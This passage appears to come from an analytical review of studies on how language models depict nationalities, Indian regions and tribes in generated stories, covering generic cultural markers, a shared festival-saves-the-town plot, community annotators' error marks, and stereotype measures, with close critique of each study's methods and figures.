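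In a made-up example, each nationality's stories make up 1/193 of the text. "Samosa" is one word in 100,000 and appears only in Indian stories, so its score for India is ln 193 ÷ ln 100,000, or about 0.46. "Village" is one word in 500 and is twice as common in Indian stories as in the text as a whole, so its score is about 0.06. Names and foods that belong to one country therefore score much higher than ordinary words that a model uses more often for that country.

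Bhatt and colleagues then replaced the top-scoring words for each nationality with the same blank, starting with the top 1 percent, then the top 2 percent, and so on up to 99 percent. At each stage, they gave the stories to a classifier they had trained to guess the nationality from the text. They measured its success by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a nationality's stories and rarely labels other stories with that nationality.

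The classifier scored 0.968 on the original stories by GPT-4o Mini, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. With the top 11 percent of words masked, it did no better than guessing. The same happened at 9 to 17 percent for the other models. Masking random words also lowered the score, but more slowly.

Masking could also make stories unidentifiable by turning them into gibberish, so this result alone doesn't show that the stories share a template. Bhatt and colleagues therefore checked whether masking made stories on the same topic more alike. In their example, "A cat sat on the table" and "A dog sat on the floor" become identical if the animals and the places they sat are masked as markers.

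One of their measures was the longest run of text that two stories share, as a fraction of the stories' length. The paper calls this a common substring in one place and a common subsequence in another, but a substring has to be unbroken, while a subsequence can skip words. The cat and dog sentences share the three-word substring "sat on the" and the four-word subsequence "A … sat on the".

The reported values are only about 1 to 4 percent, so the measure must be the longest unbroken substring that two stories share. A shared subsequence, which allows gaps, would be much longer for any two English stories because both repeat words like "the", "and" and "was". For GPT-4o Mini, masking increased the value between nationalities from 1.35 to 1.61 percent, or from about seven words to eight in a 500-word story.

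The other measure was the number of four-word sequences that appear in both stories, divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average for pairs of stories on the same topic but for different nationalities.

| Model | Share of words masked | Overlap in original stories | Overlap with markers masked | Overlap with random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% | 3.76% | 1.41% |
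| GPT-4o Mini | 11% | 1.61% | 2.06% | 0.80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 0.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% | 1.25% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 1.20% |

Some of the shared sequences are easy to recognise as slots. "There lived a young boy named" and a blank turned up in stories for all 193 nationalities. In 163 of them, there was a school called something Academy or Elementary. The Canadian school was Maplewood, the Japanese one was Sakura, and one of the Korean schools was called Hanbok, which is a traditional Korean dress. (Some markers are also offensive stereotypes, and for Llama 3.1 8B one of the words that marked Cameroon was "tribal".)

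The comparison with random words probably exaggerates the effect. Removing the markers raises overlap, while removing random words cuts it by about half. But for GPT-4o Mini, random masking halved the overlap between nationalities and barely changed the overlap between stories for the same nationality, which went from 2.17 to 2.24 percent. This suggests that the researchers drew one random word list for each nationality. If so, a common word like "went" might disappear from the Indian stories and stay in the Brazilian ones, which would break up sequences the two sets shared.

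A rough calculation supports this. If each nationality loses its own random 11 percent of words, the chance that a word is masked in both of two nationalities or in neither is 0.89² + 0.11², or about 0.80. For all four words in a shared sequence, the chance is 0.80⁴, or about 0.42. So overlap should fall by a little more than half, which is about what happened. Masking the same random words in every nationality would be a fairer comparison.

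The rise in overlap from masking the markers doesn't depend on that comparison, but only part of it reflects nationality. For GPT-4o Mini, overlap rose by 28 percent between nationalities and by 14 percent within them. Masking names also makes two Indian stories identical if they differ only in calling the boy Arjun or Aarav. Perhaps half the rise is therefore due to the ordinary variation in names found in any collection of stories.

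A bigger objection is that the overlap stays very low even with the markers masked. About 98 percent of the four-word sequences in a pair of GPT-4o Mini stories appear in only one of them. Bhatt and colleagues answer this by comparing nationalities. After masking, stories for different nationalities overlapped 83 percent as much as stories for the same nationality, up from 74 percent before. So a story for an Indian child shared almost as much wording with one for a Brazilian child as with another for an Indian child. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for a shared template, though it would be more convincing if the model repeated itself more within a nationality, since an overlap of around 2 percent leaves little repetition to compare.

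The classifier result has its own weaknesses. Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on complete stories, where it could succeed by learning that Aarav is an Indian name and Haruto a Japanese one. The stories may also often mention the child's country, since the prompt did. With such clear clues available, the classifier could do well without learning subtler signs, such as who makes the decisions in a family. Its training data also contained no masked stories, and a classifier trained on those might do much better than guessing. "Indistinguishable" is too strong a word for the masked stories, because those for the same nationality are still more alike than those for different ones, so some national signal must remain.

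Blanks may also replace more than 11 percent of a typical story. The 11 percent is a share of all the different words in the stories for all 193 nationalities, including thousands of names and foods that never appear in the stories for, say, India. Those words get the lowest possible score for India, so the top 11 percent comes from words that Indian stories do use, and could be a large part of them.

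The study also has no stories by human authors for comparison. Children's books everywhere have stock openings and tidy morals, so a few hundred of them with the names masked might overlap a good deal too. The results therefore show that these models reuse phrases across nationalities, but not that they do so more than people would.

### One plot for 236 countries

Counting shared phrases can also miss a shared plot, because a model can tell the same story in different words each time. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) examined plots by reading the stories.

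In January 2025, they sent GPT-4o Mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", and the same for 235 other countries and territories, 50 times each. This gave them 11,800 stories. They included the odd word "potential" because without it the model had often summarised existing novels in early tests, and later tended to write in the language of the country. (Even so, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories came back in those languages.)

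The stories totalled almost 20 million words, so the researchers couldn't read them all. They counted words across the whole collection, read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, and read samples from many other countries. They also asked colleagues to read stories from countries they knew. After about ten stories from a country, they found the same kinds of content recurring.

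Most of the American stories have the same plot. A woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the city. An old friend or neighbour tells her that the town is losing touch with its history, or that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event, which revives the town, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and 14 of those are called "The Last Train Home".

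The Norwegian stories set this plot in a village by a fjord. A young woman called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin walks into the forest, often because of an old map or a story from her grandmother. There she meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. In most of the stories, she solves the problem by organising the community. Twenty of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". In one of the stories for Ghana, the young people are too absorbed in their smartphones to remember the old ways, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances.

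Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Norway, point out that even the Norwegian details are unconvincing. Freya is a very rare name there, and deep pine forests don't usually grow next to fjords. The plot is even less convincing. In the best-known Norwegian folktales, a boy called Askeladden, or Ash Lad, leaves an oppressive family, beats his opponents with simple tricks and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He never thinks of going home, and he doesn't hold a festival.

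They think the plot may come from American romance. It closely resembles the Hallmark Channel's television films, except that it has no love story. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 Hallmark films, which found that the heroine returns to her hometown in 40 percent of them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests only on resemblance, since OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o Mini was trained on.

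If the reading is right, the masking test greatly understates how similar the stories are, because two stories can share a plot, such as a festival saving a village, without sharing any sentences. In stories by GPT-4o Mini, Bhatt and colleagues found that two on the same topic had only about 2 percent of their four-word sequences in common, while Rettberg and Wigers, using the same model, found essentially one plot across countries even with no set topic. The prompts were different, and one study asked for children's stories, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

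The study's weak point is that nobody counted the plots. Rettberg and Wigers closely read stories from four countries, which supplied 200 of the 11,800 stories, or less than 2 percent. The article gives no figure for how many of the others they sampled or how many of those had the standard plot. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), which asks the same question about India's regional oral traditions, notes that the article discusses only two of the Indian stories. Rettberg and Wigers already had GPT-4o Mini write a 50-word summary of every story for another part of their analysis, so two people could easily code a few hundred summaries from random countries for the standard plot and check how often they agreed.

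Coders could record each plot with a system like the one the folklorist Vladimir Propp published in 1928 for Russian folktales. Propp broke each tale into standard events, such as leaving home or fighting a villain, and wrote the tale as a string of symbols. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) applies the idea to Chinese fiction by language models. In five continuations of the same opening by the Chinese model DeepSeek, the hero starts with amnesia, learns something, faces a growing conflict, gains a power or a distinguishing mark and fights a battle. Coders could write the national stories as strings too, and check whether two stories for different countries have the same events in the same order about as often as two stories for the same country.

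Such a count would also need to include cases where nationality does change the story. American stories have no supernatural beliefs, while the Norwegian ones are full of forest spirits. Some Indian protagonists want to leave the village for an education rather than save it, although many of them come back. In one Palestinian story, a girl and her grandmother are picking olives when soldiers surround a group of young men and attack them with batons. The village responds with marches, olive planting and a festival, but the soldiers return and the conflict is unresolved at the end. Although this story still includes a festival, replacing "Palestinian" with "Norwegian" would make no sense.

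Naming a nationality in the prompt may itself lead the model to the plot about tradition. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a finding that language models' stories about non-Western children disproportionately emphasize cultural heritage and family. A request for "a Ghanaian story" rather than "a story" suggests that the story should be about being Ghanaian, and a festival of traditional dance is an easy way to meet that request. If so, the model is using one plot about national identity for every nation, rather than adding a nationality to a plot it would have used anyway.

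Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. The 50 stories they generated without a nationality in the prompt could help answer this. If those protagonists also save small towns with festivals, the plot is GPT-4o Mini's default, but if the stories are about something else, such as detectives or astronauts, then the word "Norwegian" or "Ghanaian" in the prompt is responsible.

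Asking for an existing story avoids some of this uncertainty because the output can be compared with an original. In *"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers*, Refsum (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude for a Norwegian folktale about a girl who discovers that her suitor murders women. She prompted them in Norwegian, collected 32 versions in September 2025, and compared them with the nine that folklorists had recorded in Norway.

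When she asked for a Norwegian version of the tale, using its number in the international index of folktales, the results were markedly similar to "The Robber Bridegroom", the German version by the Brothers Grimm. Their Norwegian elements were mostly props. DeepSeek added a note to one version saying that it had Norwegian features such as a farm setting, cured meat and a barn.

The models missed differences that affect how the tale works. In every recorded Norwegian version, the suitor's house is beautiful and grand, so the girl walks through rooms full of riches with a growing sense that something is wrong. In all but two of their versions, the models made the house dark, dirty or derelict, as the Grimms did. The models also made the girl uneasy about the suitor from the start, which removes much of the surprise.

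When Refsum asked for the tale by its title instead, most of the results were invented stories that bore little resemblance to it. Several borrowed from other folktales in which the heroine falls in love with a bear or searches for a lover who has disappeared. Two of the best-loved tales in Norway have this plot, so the models had some Norwegian storytelling to draw on but attached it to the wrong title.

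## Vague terms and wrong details in place of local knowledge

In a story about a wedding in Kolkata, GPT-4 called the decorative art "rangoli". A reader objected that the right word was *alpana*. Both are designs on the ground. People usually make rangoli with coloured powder, while Bengalis paint alpana with white rice paste. Indians everywhere know the word "rangoli", so few readers outside Bengal would notice anything wrong.

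*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects this objection and about three thousand others from people who read AI-written stories about their own part of India. Many concern food, music, clothes and customs, so they show whether models also replace local terms with general ones when describing things other than a person's tribe or caste.

### Seven kinds of complaint

The researchers began by finding out what readers would object to. They recruited 24 people at an academic institution in India, most of them in their twenties. Nine met in three focus groups, each made up of people from neighbouring regions, and the other fifteen worked alone. Everyone read at least three English stories that GPT-4 had written about places or identities like their own. One prompt asked for a story about growing up in Chennai. The readers highlighted anything that seemed wrong and explained why, and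 the researchers sorted the comments under 18 labels and then into seven categories.

| Category | In the story | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Oversimplification | "Rangoli" at a Kolkata wedding | The local art is alpana |
| Cliché | Filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian home | Many people there prefer tea |
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wearing a *mundavalya*, a Maharashtrian ornament | Only the bride and groom wear it |
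| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune decorated for a single wedding | No ordinary family could afford it |
| Factual error | A market in Guntur called "Guntur Uppala Kambam" | The market doesn't exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | "Ferguson College" in Pune | The spelling is "Fergusson" |
| Logical error | A temple priest called Father Thomas | He would work in a church |

Oversimplification is the category closest to the generic label. The instructions for the later, larger part of the study describe it as vagueness that makes "culturally unique elements seem similar across regions", and the usual fix is a more specific word.

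A cliché may use the right word. South Indians do drink filter coffee, but the reader complained that not all of them do. The mundavalya is also real and correctly named, so someone who only looked up the names in the story would find nothing wrong. It takes someone who has been to such weddings to see that a guest shouldn't be wearing one. The market in Guntur is invented, which anyone with a good map could check. Inventions like this count as factual errors, and an invented caste name presumably would too.

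### Wider words and better-known neighbours

"Kolkata fish curry" is the example most like "tribal". It isn't false, since people in Kolkata eat a lot of fish curry, but the city has no single dish by that name. It has many fish dishes with their own names, such as *shorshe ilish* (hilsa in mustard sauce). A reader can't tell from the phrase which fish is used or what is in the sauce.

The third example contains a wrong detail rather than a vague term. In a story set in Kerala, "Carnatic music" drifted from a temple at dawn. A reader replied that the early-morning music of Kerala's temples is called *sopanam*. "Carnatic" is a specific term for the classical music of South India, which has its own repertoire and rules. The model had used the name of a more famous tradition nearby, so a search for generic terms would miss the error. The complaint could just as well have been classified as cultural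 inaccuracy.

Calling an alpana a "rangoli" falls somewhere between using a vague term and getting a detail wrong. Many Indians use "rangoli" for any floor design, but the word also suggests coloured powder, which is wrong for alpana.

In the larger part of the study, readers found more details borrowed from better-known neighbouring regions. One story had a Gujarati dancer in a *lehenga*, a long skirt worn across much of northern India, where the reader expected a *chaniya choli*. In another, a father played the *dotara*, which the reader placed in Bengal and Bihar. The reader suggested the *kendra* as a comparable instrument from Odisha.

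The same thing happened in a story about the Bodo, a Scheduled Tribe who live mainly in the north-eastern state of Assam. The characters called their elders "Deuta" and "Aita", words that the reader said have nothing to do with the Bodo community. Both come from Assamese, the most widely spoken language in the state. Another story included a tribute to a great Bodo warrior called Ongzo, but the reader knew of no such person. Replacing "tribal" with "Bodo" would not have improved either story much.

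### What 108 readers marked

For the larger part of the study, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 community annotators through AI4Bharat, a language technology lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The annotators came from 71 cities, towns and villages, and each spoke one of 13 Indian languages natively. Each read five stories about a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language. They highlighted and commented on anything that fell into one of the seven categories or seemed odd in another way.

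Six models released in 2024 or 2025 wrote the stories: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Aya 32B. The prompts set a length of about 1,000 words. Each annotator's five stories came from five different models. There were 540 stories in total, or about 90 per model.

The annotators made 2,925 marks, an average of 5.42 per story, and 88 percent of the stories had at least one. The marks include spelling mistakes and plot holes, so the 88 percent is not the share of stories that said something false about a culture. The instructions also described clichés, unlikely scenarios and vague descriptions as "not necessarily errors" and invited comments on anything that stood out as weird or out of place.

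The paper doesn't report what share of the marks were for oversimplification. The only firm limit comes from the English stories, where cultural inaccuracies were the most frequent category, at 0.8 marks per story. Oversimplification therefore averaged at most 0.8 marks per English story.

Even an exact count would probably be too low, because annotators could only highlight words that were in the story. They could mark the word "rangoli", but had nothing to mark when a story described a Kolkata wedding without mentioning the floor. A vague word is also easier to overlook than a wrong one, especially when the annotator uses it with people from other states.

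### Languages and small towns

The researchers sorted the languages by how much text is available for training models. English was the only high-resource language. Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil were in the middle group. The low-resource group had nine languages, including Telugu, Marathi, Urdu and Odia, the main language of Odisha.

Stories in the middle group had 56 percent more marks than the English ones, and stories in the low-resource group had more than three times as many. The median story in the middle group had 2 more marks than the median English story. For the low-resource group, the paper's text gives a gap of 4.5 marks, but a table in the appendix gives 4. The table is probably right, because it also puts the low-resource group 2 marks above the middle group, which is 2 marks above English.

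The paper also reports Cliff's delta, a measure of how much two groups overlap. For two groups of stories $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$\delta = P(X>Y)-P(X<Y)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of marks in a story picked at random from each group. The value is 0 if neither group tends to have more marks, and 1 or −1 if every story in one group has more than every story in the other. Between English and the low-resource languages it was −0.48. In other words, the English story would have fewer marks than the other one much more often than it would have more, but there would be plenty of exceptions.

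Most of this difference has little to do with local knowledge. Outside English, linguistic errors were the most common kind marked, and they increased the most. But cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the middle group and 0.4 in low-resource languages such as Odia.

The size of the place made a smaller difference. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more mark than stories set in cities of a million or more. The gap between the smallest places and mid-sized cities was also one mark, but the two groups overlapped almost completely (delta = −0.11). Every model except Aya made more errors for the smallest places than for the biggest.

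The researchers compared places without adjusting for language, so the differences might arise because annotators from small towns read more stories in low-resource languages. But cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most from big cities to small places. Cultural inaccuracies are less common in low-resource languages, so more stories in those languages would have made them less frequent. The models probably have less information about small towns, as Bhagat and colleagues suggest, or at least make more mistakes when they write about them.

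### Fewer errors by saying less

Cultural inaccuracies drop outside English at least partly because the stories mention fewer customs, so there are fewer to get wrong. To check this, the researchers counted culturally specific items, which are words for things that belong to a culture, such as a dish, a garment, a rite or a kinship term. GPT-4.1 listed the items in every story, one category at a time. The median number of items was 8 lower in the middle group of languages than in English, and 11 lower in the low-resource group.

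The average story had about 69 items, so 8 fewer is a drop of about 12 percent, which closely matches the fall in cultural inaccuracies from 0.8 to 0.7. But 11 fewer is a drop of only 16 percent, and inaccuracies in the low-resource languages fell by half, so something else must account for most of that fall. Perhaps annotators who were busy correcting the grammar paid less attention to the customs.

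The same question arises when comparing models. In the table, marks per 100 items are marks per story divided by items per story, times 100. Annotators rated each story from 1 to 5 for how relatable it was.

| Model | Marks per story | Items per story | Marks per 100 items | Items per sentence | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
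| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Llama has the fewest marks per story, just ahead of Gemini. But Gemini's stories had nearly twice as many items, so it made 4.5 errors per 100 items, compared with Llama's 7.7. By this measure Gemini is clearly the best of the six, and Llama is fourth, almost level with GPT-4.1. At the same error rate, Llama's stories would average 6.7 marks if they had 87 items each.

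Marks per 100 items is a crude measure, because not every mark concerns a culturally specific item such as a dish or garment. Some marks are for a misspelled college or a character who oversleeps before the alarm rings. Bhagat and colleagues also report that Llama misrepresented 8.6% of items and Gemini 4.5%. These figures are close to the crude ones because the researchers told GPT-4.1 to pick out one element for every mark and gave it a category that included wrong spellings. Many of the "misrepresented items" may therefore be ordinary language errors.

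The item count has its own weakness, which matters more for generic labels. It measures how much culture a story mentions, but not how precisely. "Rangoli" and "alpana" count as one item each, "Kolkata fish curry" counts as food, and "a tribal dance" would presumably count under the arts, so a model could raise its score by adding many general terms. The definitions are also broad enough to cover furniture, transport and etiquette, which helps explain how Gemini reached 87 items, or about one for every eleven or twelve words of a 1,000-word story.

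According to Bhagat and colleagues, some models, such as Llama, fail by writing generic stories with little cultural detail, while others, such as Qwen and Aya, include the detail but get it wrong.

Their own figures don't fit this very well. Llama's 45.7 items per story and 2.1 items per sentence imply stories of about 22 sentences, while Gemini's figures imply about 41. The two models mention the same number of items per sentence, so Llama's stories may have been short rather than generic. Gemma had the least detail per sentence, at 1.1 items, though it may also just write shorter sentences. Qwen and Aya made the most errors, but three other models used more items than either of them.

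Across the six models, the number of items was almost unrelated to the number of marks. Gemini had the most items and the second-fewest marks, so a better model can improve on both. The trade-off applies to a single model writing about a place it doesn't know well. If each item has an 8 percent chance of being wrong, a story with 80 items will contain 6.4 errors on average, and a story with 40 will contain 3.2. The model can halve its errors by including half as many items, without learning anything about the place.

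A developer who only counted errors would reward vague wording, and so would one who taught a model to write "decorations" whenever it was unsure between rangoli and alpana. Readers might not like the result. Llama and Gemini had nearly the same number of marks, but annotators rated Gemini's stories 4.1 for relatability and Llama's 3.3. Over all the stories, the rank correlation between marks and relatability was only −0.27, so errors explain a fairly small part of what readers liked or disliked. But Gemini's higher score may reflect style as much as detail, and GPT-4.1 scored no better than Llama even though its stories had 30 more items.

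Bhagat and colleagues suggest that a model could ask a follow-up question, decline, or offer several versions instead of leaving out a cultural detail or guessing at it. If the model asked, someone who wanted a story about a wedding in Odisha could say which community the couple belongs to.

### One reader per story

The 108 annotators each read five different stories, so each of the 540 stories had only one reader. Nobody knows how often a second reader from the same town would have marked the same passages. Bhagat and colleagues accept that such judgments are subjective, and that one person may object to something another finds accurate. Some marks look debatable. One annotator objected to dosas at a Tamil lunch because people traditionally eat them for breakfast. Another marked a temple's height of 200 feet because the real height is 216 feet. That error counts as one mark, the same as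 an invented warrior.

The spread of the marks suggests that annotators differed considerably in strictness. If the marks had fallen at random, at an average of 5.42 per story, only $e^{-5.42}$, or 0.4 percent, of the stories would have had none. That would be two or three stories, but 12 percent, or about 65, had none. Language explains some of this, since English stories had far fewer marks than the others. But even at an average of 3 marks per story, only 5 percent would have had none, so some annotators or some stories must have been very different from the average.

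This matters most for small differences. Llama's lead over Gemini is 0.4 marks per story, based on about 90 stories each, and a few strict annotators could have produced it. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between Gemini and Aya, or between English and the low-resource languages. The paper gives no margins of error for the individual models.

The study also doesn't compare the models with human writers. A novelist from Delhi who set a story in a small town in Kerala would probably call the temple music Carnatic too, and a strict annotator from the same town would mark a few passages even in a local author's story. Having the same annotators mark published stories about their towns, without being told who wrote them, would show how far 5.42 is from the figure for human writers.

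Annotators can also miss errors about communities they don't know well. The researchers asked each annotator for a region and, optionally, gender, age and religion, but not caste or tribe. Someone from a town in Odisha would notice the wrong instrument or the wrong word for grandmother, but might not notice if a Sora funeral ended with a *go'ter*, which belongs to the Gadaba. The study therefore can't give an error rate for stories about Scheduled Tribes, and if the annotators mostly belonged to larger communities, they probably missed some errors in those stories.

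### What the prompts asked for

The stories came from twelve prompts that gave a place and a situation but no other local information. The researchers based the prompts on a model by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who pictured culture as an onion with symbols on the outside, followed by heroes and rituals, and values at the core. In a prompt about symbols, a character goes to the local market, and in one about values, a young person is torn between a traditional value and a personal desire.

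These short prompts steer the model toward displaying a culture. They call for festivals, weddings, prayer services and school projects about a cultural symbol, and one requests descriptions of clothing, food and music. A story that has to display a culture will mention more cultural items than a detective story set in the same town, so it will have more chances to get them wrong. It will probably also have more clichés, because the easiest way to show that a story takes place in Kerala is to include something everyone associates with Kerala.

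The prompt about heroes is especially demanding because it asks for a story about a teenager with a school project on "a legendary or iconic hero from their culture", and the place could be a village. If a model can't produce a real local hero, it has to use a famous one from the wider region or make one up. Ongzo and "Khallua" may both have come from this prompt. Khallua's tales echoed through a village in another story, but the annotator knew of no such figure in Odia myth or history. A person who asked for such a story would probably name the hero.

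In another prompt, a tourist visits a local family and learns about unfamiliar traditions. A vague term can be the right choice here, for the same reason that a clerk from the plains might say "tribals". A tourist on her first evening in Kolkata could easily call her dinner a fish curry, and her host could then tell her its name. An annotator would be right to mark "fish curry" only if the dish was never named in the story.

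Bhagat and colleagues used bare prompts to see what the models would supply on their own, and they acknowledge that richer prompts might change the proportion of errors. A user who mentions alpana in the request will very likely get a story with alpana in it, but users who don't know to ask for it are the most likely to get "rangoli" instead.

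## The stereotypes that come with a label

A story about an unnamed tribe still needs several hundred words of detail, and the model draws it from whatever its training text associates with the word "tribal". Suppose a model learned from equal amounts of text about each of Odisha's 62 tribes, and that the *guar*, the Sora stone-planting, appears in 90 percent of the Sora text and nowhere else, while drums appear in 60 percent of the text about every tribe. If the prompt names the Sora, the *guar* is the likelier detail. If the prompt only says "tribal", the relevant text covers all 62 tribes, and drums still appear in 60 percent of it but the *guar* in only about 1.5 percent.

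Averaging like this would make a story bland but not false. Stereotypes probably get into the stories because many people who write about "tribals" in general don't know any of the 62 peoples well. They write what they expect of tribes, such as closeness to nature, and the model learns those expectations along with the word. This would help explain why GPT-4 Turbo turned "tribal" deaths into celebrations.

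### Traits and roles

To count stereotypes, researchers need a rule for recognising them. They can ask people from a place which descriptions are stereotypes of them, then search the stories for those words. Or they can compare groups, as Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) did in *Marked Personas*. They had a language model describe people from different groups, then looked for words that distinguished descriptions of "marked" groups from those of groups treated as the default. (In linguistics, "woman doctor" is marked and "doctor" is unmarked.) This method needs no list of stereotypes, but it can also pick out words that are simply accurate, like "alpana" in a story about Bengalis.

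Both rules are best at finding stereotyped traits, such as "violent" or "mystic". A character's role in the plot can also be a stereotype. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) describes a story by Google's PaLM 2 in which an American developer called John mentors Priya, a new employee from India. Priya is grateful, learns quickly and becomes an asset to the company. Her traits are all flattering, and the story is harmless on its own. But if Indian characters are nearly always the ones who need help, that is a stereotype too, and finding it requires a count across many stories.

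Shieh and colleagues measure such roles with a subordination ratio:

$$R_{sub}=\frac{p(\text{group}\mid\text{subordinate})}{p(\text{group}\mid\text{dominant})}$$

A group that makes up 10 percent of the struggling students and 2 percent of the star students who tutor them has a ratio of 5. A ratio of 1 means the group is equally common in both roles.

### Stereotype words in the national stories

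Bhatt and colleagues looked for stereotyped traits among the cultural markers in their children's stories for 193 nationalities. They compared the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about countries. Its creators collected candidate stereotypes from language models, then asked raters in the region and in North America to judge them. Bhatt and colleagues counted a word as a stereotype if at least one regional rater had done so. If $V_c$ is the set of markers for country $c$ and $Z_c$ is its set of stereotypes, the overlap is

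$$\frac{|V_c\cap Z_c|}{|V_c|}$$

SeeGULL covers 156 of the 193 countries, and 61 of those had at least one match in the stories by GPT-4o Mini. Australia had the highest overlap, at 1.93 percent, followed by the United States at 1.28 percent and India at 1.09 percent.

The stories could still contain many stereotypes despite these low figures. Many markers are names, foods and places, which will rarely match a list made up mostly of traits like "witty" and "untidy". The overlap also counts each distinct word once, so "beggar" adds the same amount whether it appears in one story or five hundred.

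SeeGULL also includes three raters' scores for how offensive each stereotype is, with −1 meaning not offensive, 0 neutral, and 1 to 5 increasingly offensive. Bhatt and colleagues averaged these scores over each country's matching words. For GPT-4o Mini, the average was zero or below in 42 countries and above zero in 19. The 19 were mostly in the Global South, especially Africa and West Asia. Tunisia and Syria had the highest average, 3.667, though Serbia and Poland were also in the top ten.

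A country's score may depend on a single word. The average of one word's three whole-number ratings is always a multiple of a third, such as 2.333 or 3.667. With two words, the average would fall between thirds about half the time. The ten highest scores for GPT-4o Mini are all multiples of a third, so most of them probably come from one word each. The examples in the paper fit this: "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia. Liberia's score for Llama 3.1 8B was 2.5, which isn't a multiple of a third, and the paper lists two words for it, "barbaric" and "uneducated".

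A single word is weak evidence for ranking a country, because "violent" may describe a storm and the beggar may be someone the hero befriends. The rankings also vary greatly between models. No country is among the ten with the most offensive averages for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini, whereas Australia had the highest overlap for all five models.

The pattern across the 19 countries is stronger evidence than any one score, but part of it could come from SeeGULL's word lists. If the list for Syria consists mostly of insults and the list for Australia mostly of compliments, even random matches would make the Syrian stories look worse. Comparing the average offensiveness of the matched words with that of each country's whole list would show whether the models use the insults disproportionately.

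One of the matches was Llama 3.1 8B's marker "tribal" for Cameroon, so at least one regional rater had judged the generic label itself to be a stereotype.

A story's theme can be stereotyped even if none of its words are. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models' stories about non-Western children emphasize heritage and family. A story about a Ghanaian child could also be about losing a tooth or building a rocket, but if a model's stories about such children are nearly always about heritage, those other plots go mostly to Western children.

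Most work of this kind has used English or a few other major languages. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extends it to eight languages and systematically combines them with cultural cues in the prompt. This design can separate the effect of the story's language from the effect of stating the child's background.

### "Native American" without a nation

Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts asked for stories of up to 100 words about "American" students, workers, couples, friends and siblings, without mentioning race. Half the prompts were neutral, and half gave one character power over another, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the results describe older systems.

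The researchers estimated race from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters. They found hardly any names with even a 10 percent likelihood of being American Indian or Alaska Native, and hardly any with a likelihood above 24 percent for Pacific Islanders, whose names they took from Wikipedia. They couldn't calculate a subordination ratio for strongly Native American or Pacific Islander names because the models used so few of them.

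The name method probably exaggerates the absence of Native Americans. They are a very small share of Florida's voters, and many have names like John or Sarah, so few names could belong to Native Americans even 10 percent of the time. A Native American character named Sarah would count almost entirely as White.

A text search avoids this problem. Shieh and colleagues also searched for broad terms such as "Native American" and for particular names such as "Muscogee" and "Samoa". These terms were rare, and most Native American and Pacific Islander nations never appeared. Their absence from half a million stories is striking, even though a 100-word story about a maths lesson has little reason to mention anyone's nation.

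The researchers then read a sample of the stories for stereotypes. One they found was the "Noble Savage", the old literary figure of an Indigenous person who is pure, wise and close to nature. It is the same kind of stereotype as the "naturalistic" tribal funeral, and neither requires knowledge of a particular people. Because stories with Native American characters were so rare, the reading shows that the stereotype occurred but not how often a typical user would have seen it.

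### Trainees, patients and friends

In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied nationality in the same 500,000 stories. They define the Global Majority as the 135 members of the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc made up mostly of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They trained GPT-4.1 Mini to identify which character, if any, a word like "Mexican" referred to, since the word might describe food instead.

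In the neutral stories, other countries appeared mostly as food, languages or places to visit. Only 210 stories gave a character a nationality other than American, while 11,620 mentioned another country in some other way. In the stories with a power difference, 145 foreign references were to the dominant character and 8,919 were to the subordinated one, 61.5 times as many. Italy accounted for 42 percent of the references to dominant characters, and nearly all of those characters were teaching someone to cook Italian food. No dominant character was linked to an African country.

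The prompts created much of this imbalance. If a prompt asks for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", the model can make the star Mexican only by making her Mexican American, but it can give the struggling student any nationality. The ratio of 61.5 would be large even for a model with no bias about Mexicans.

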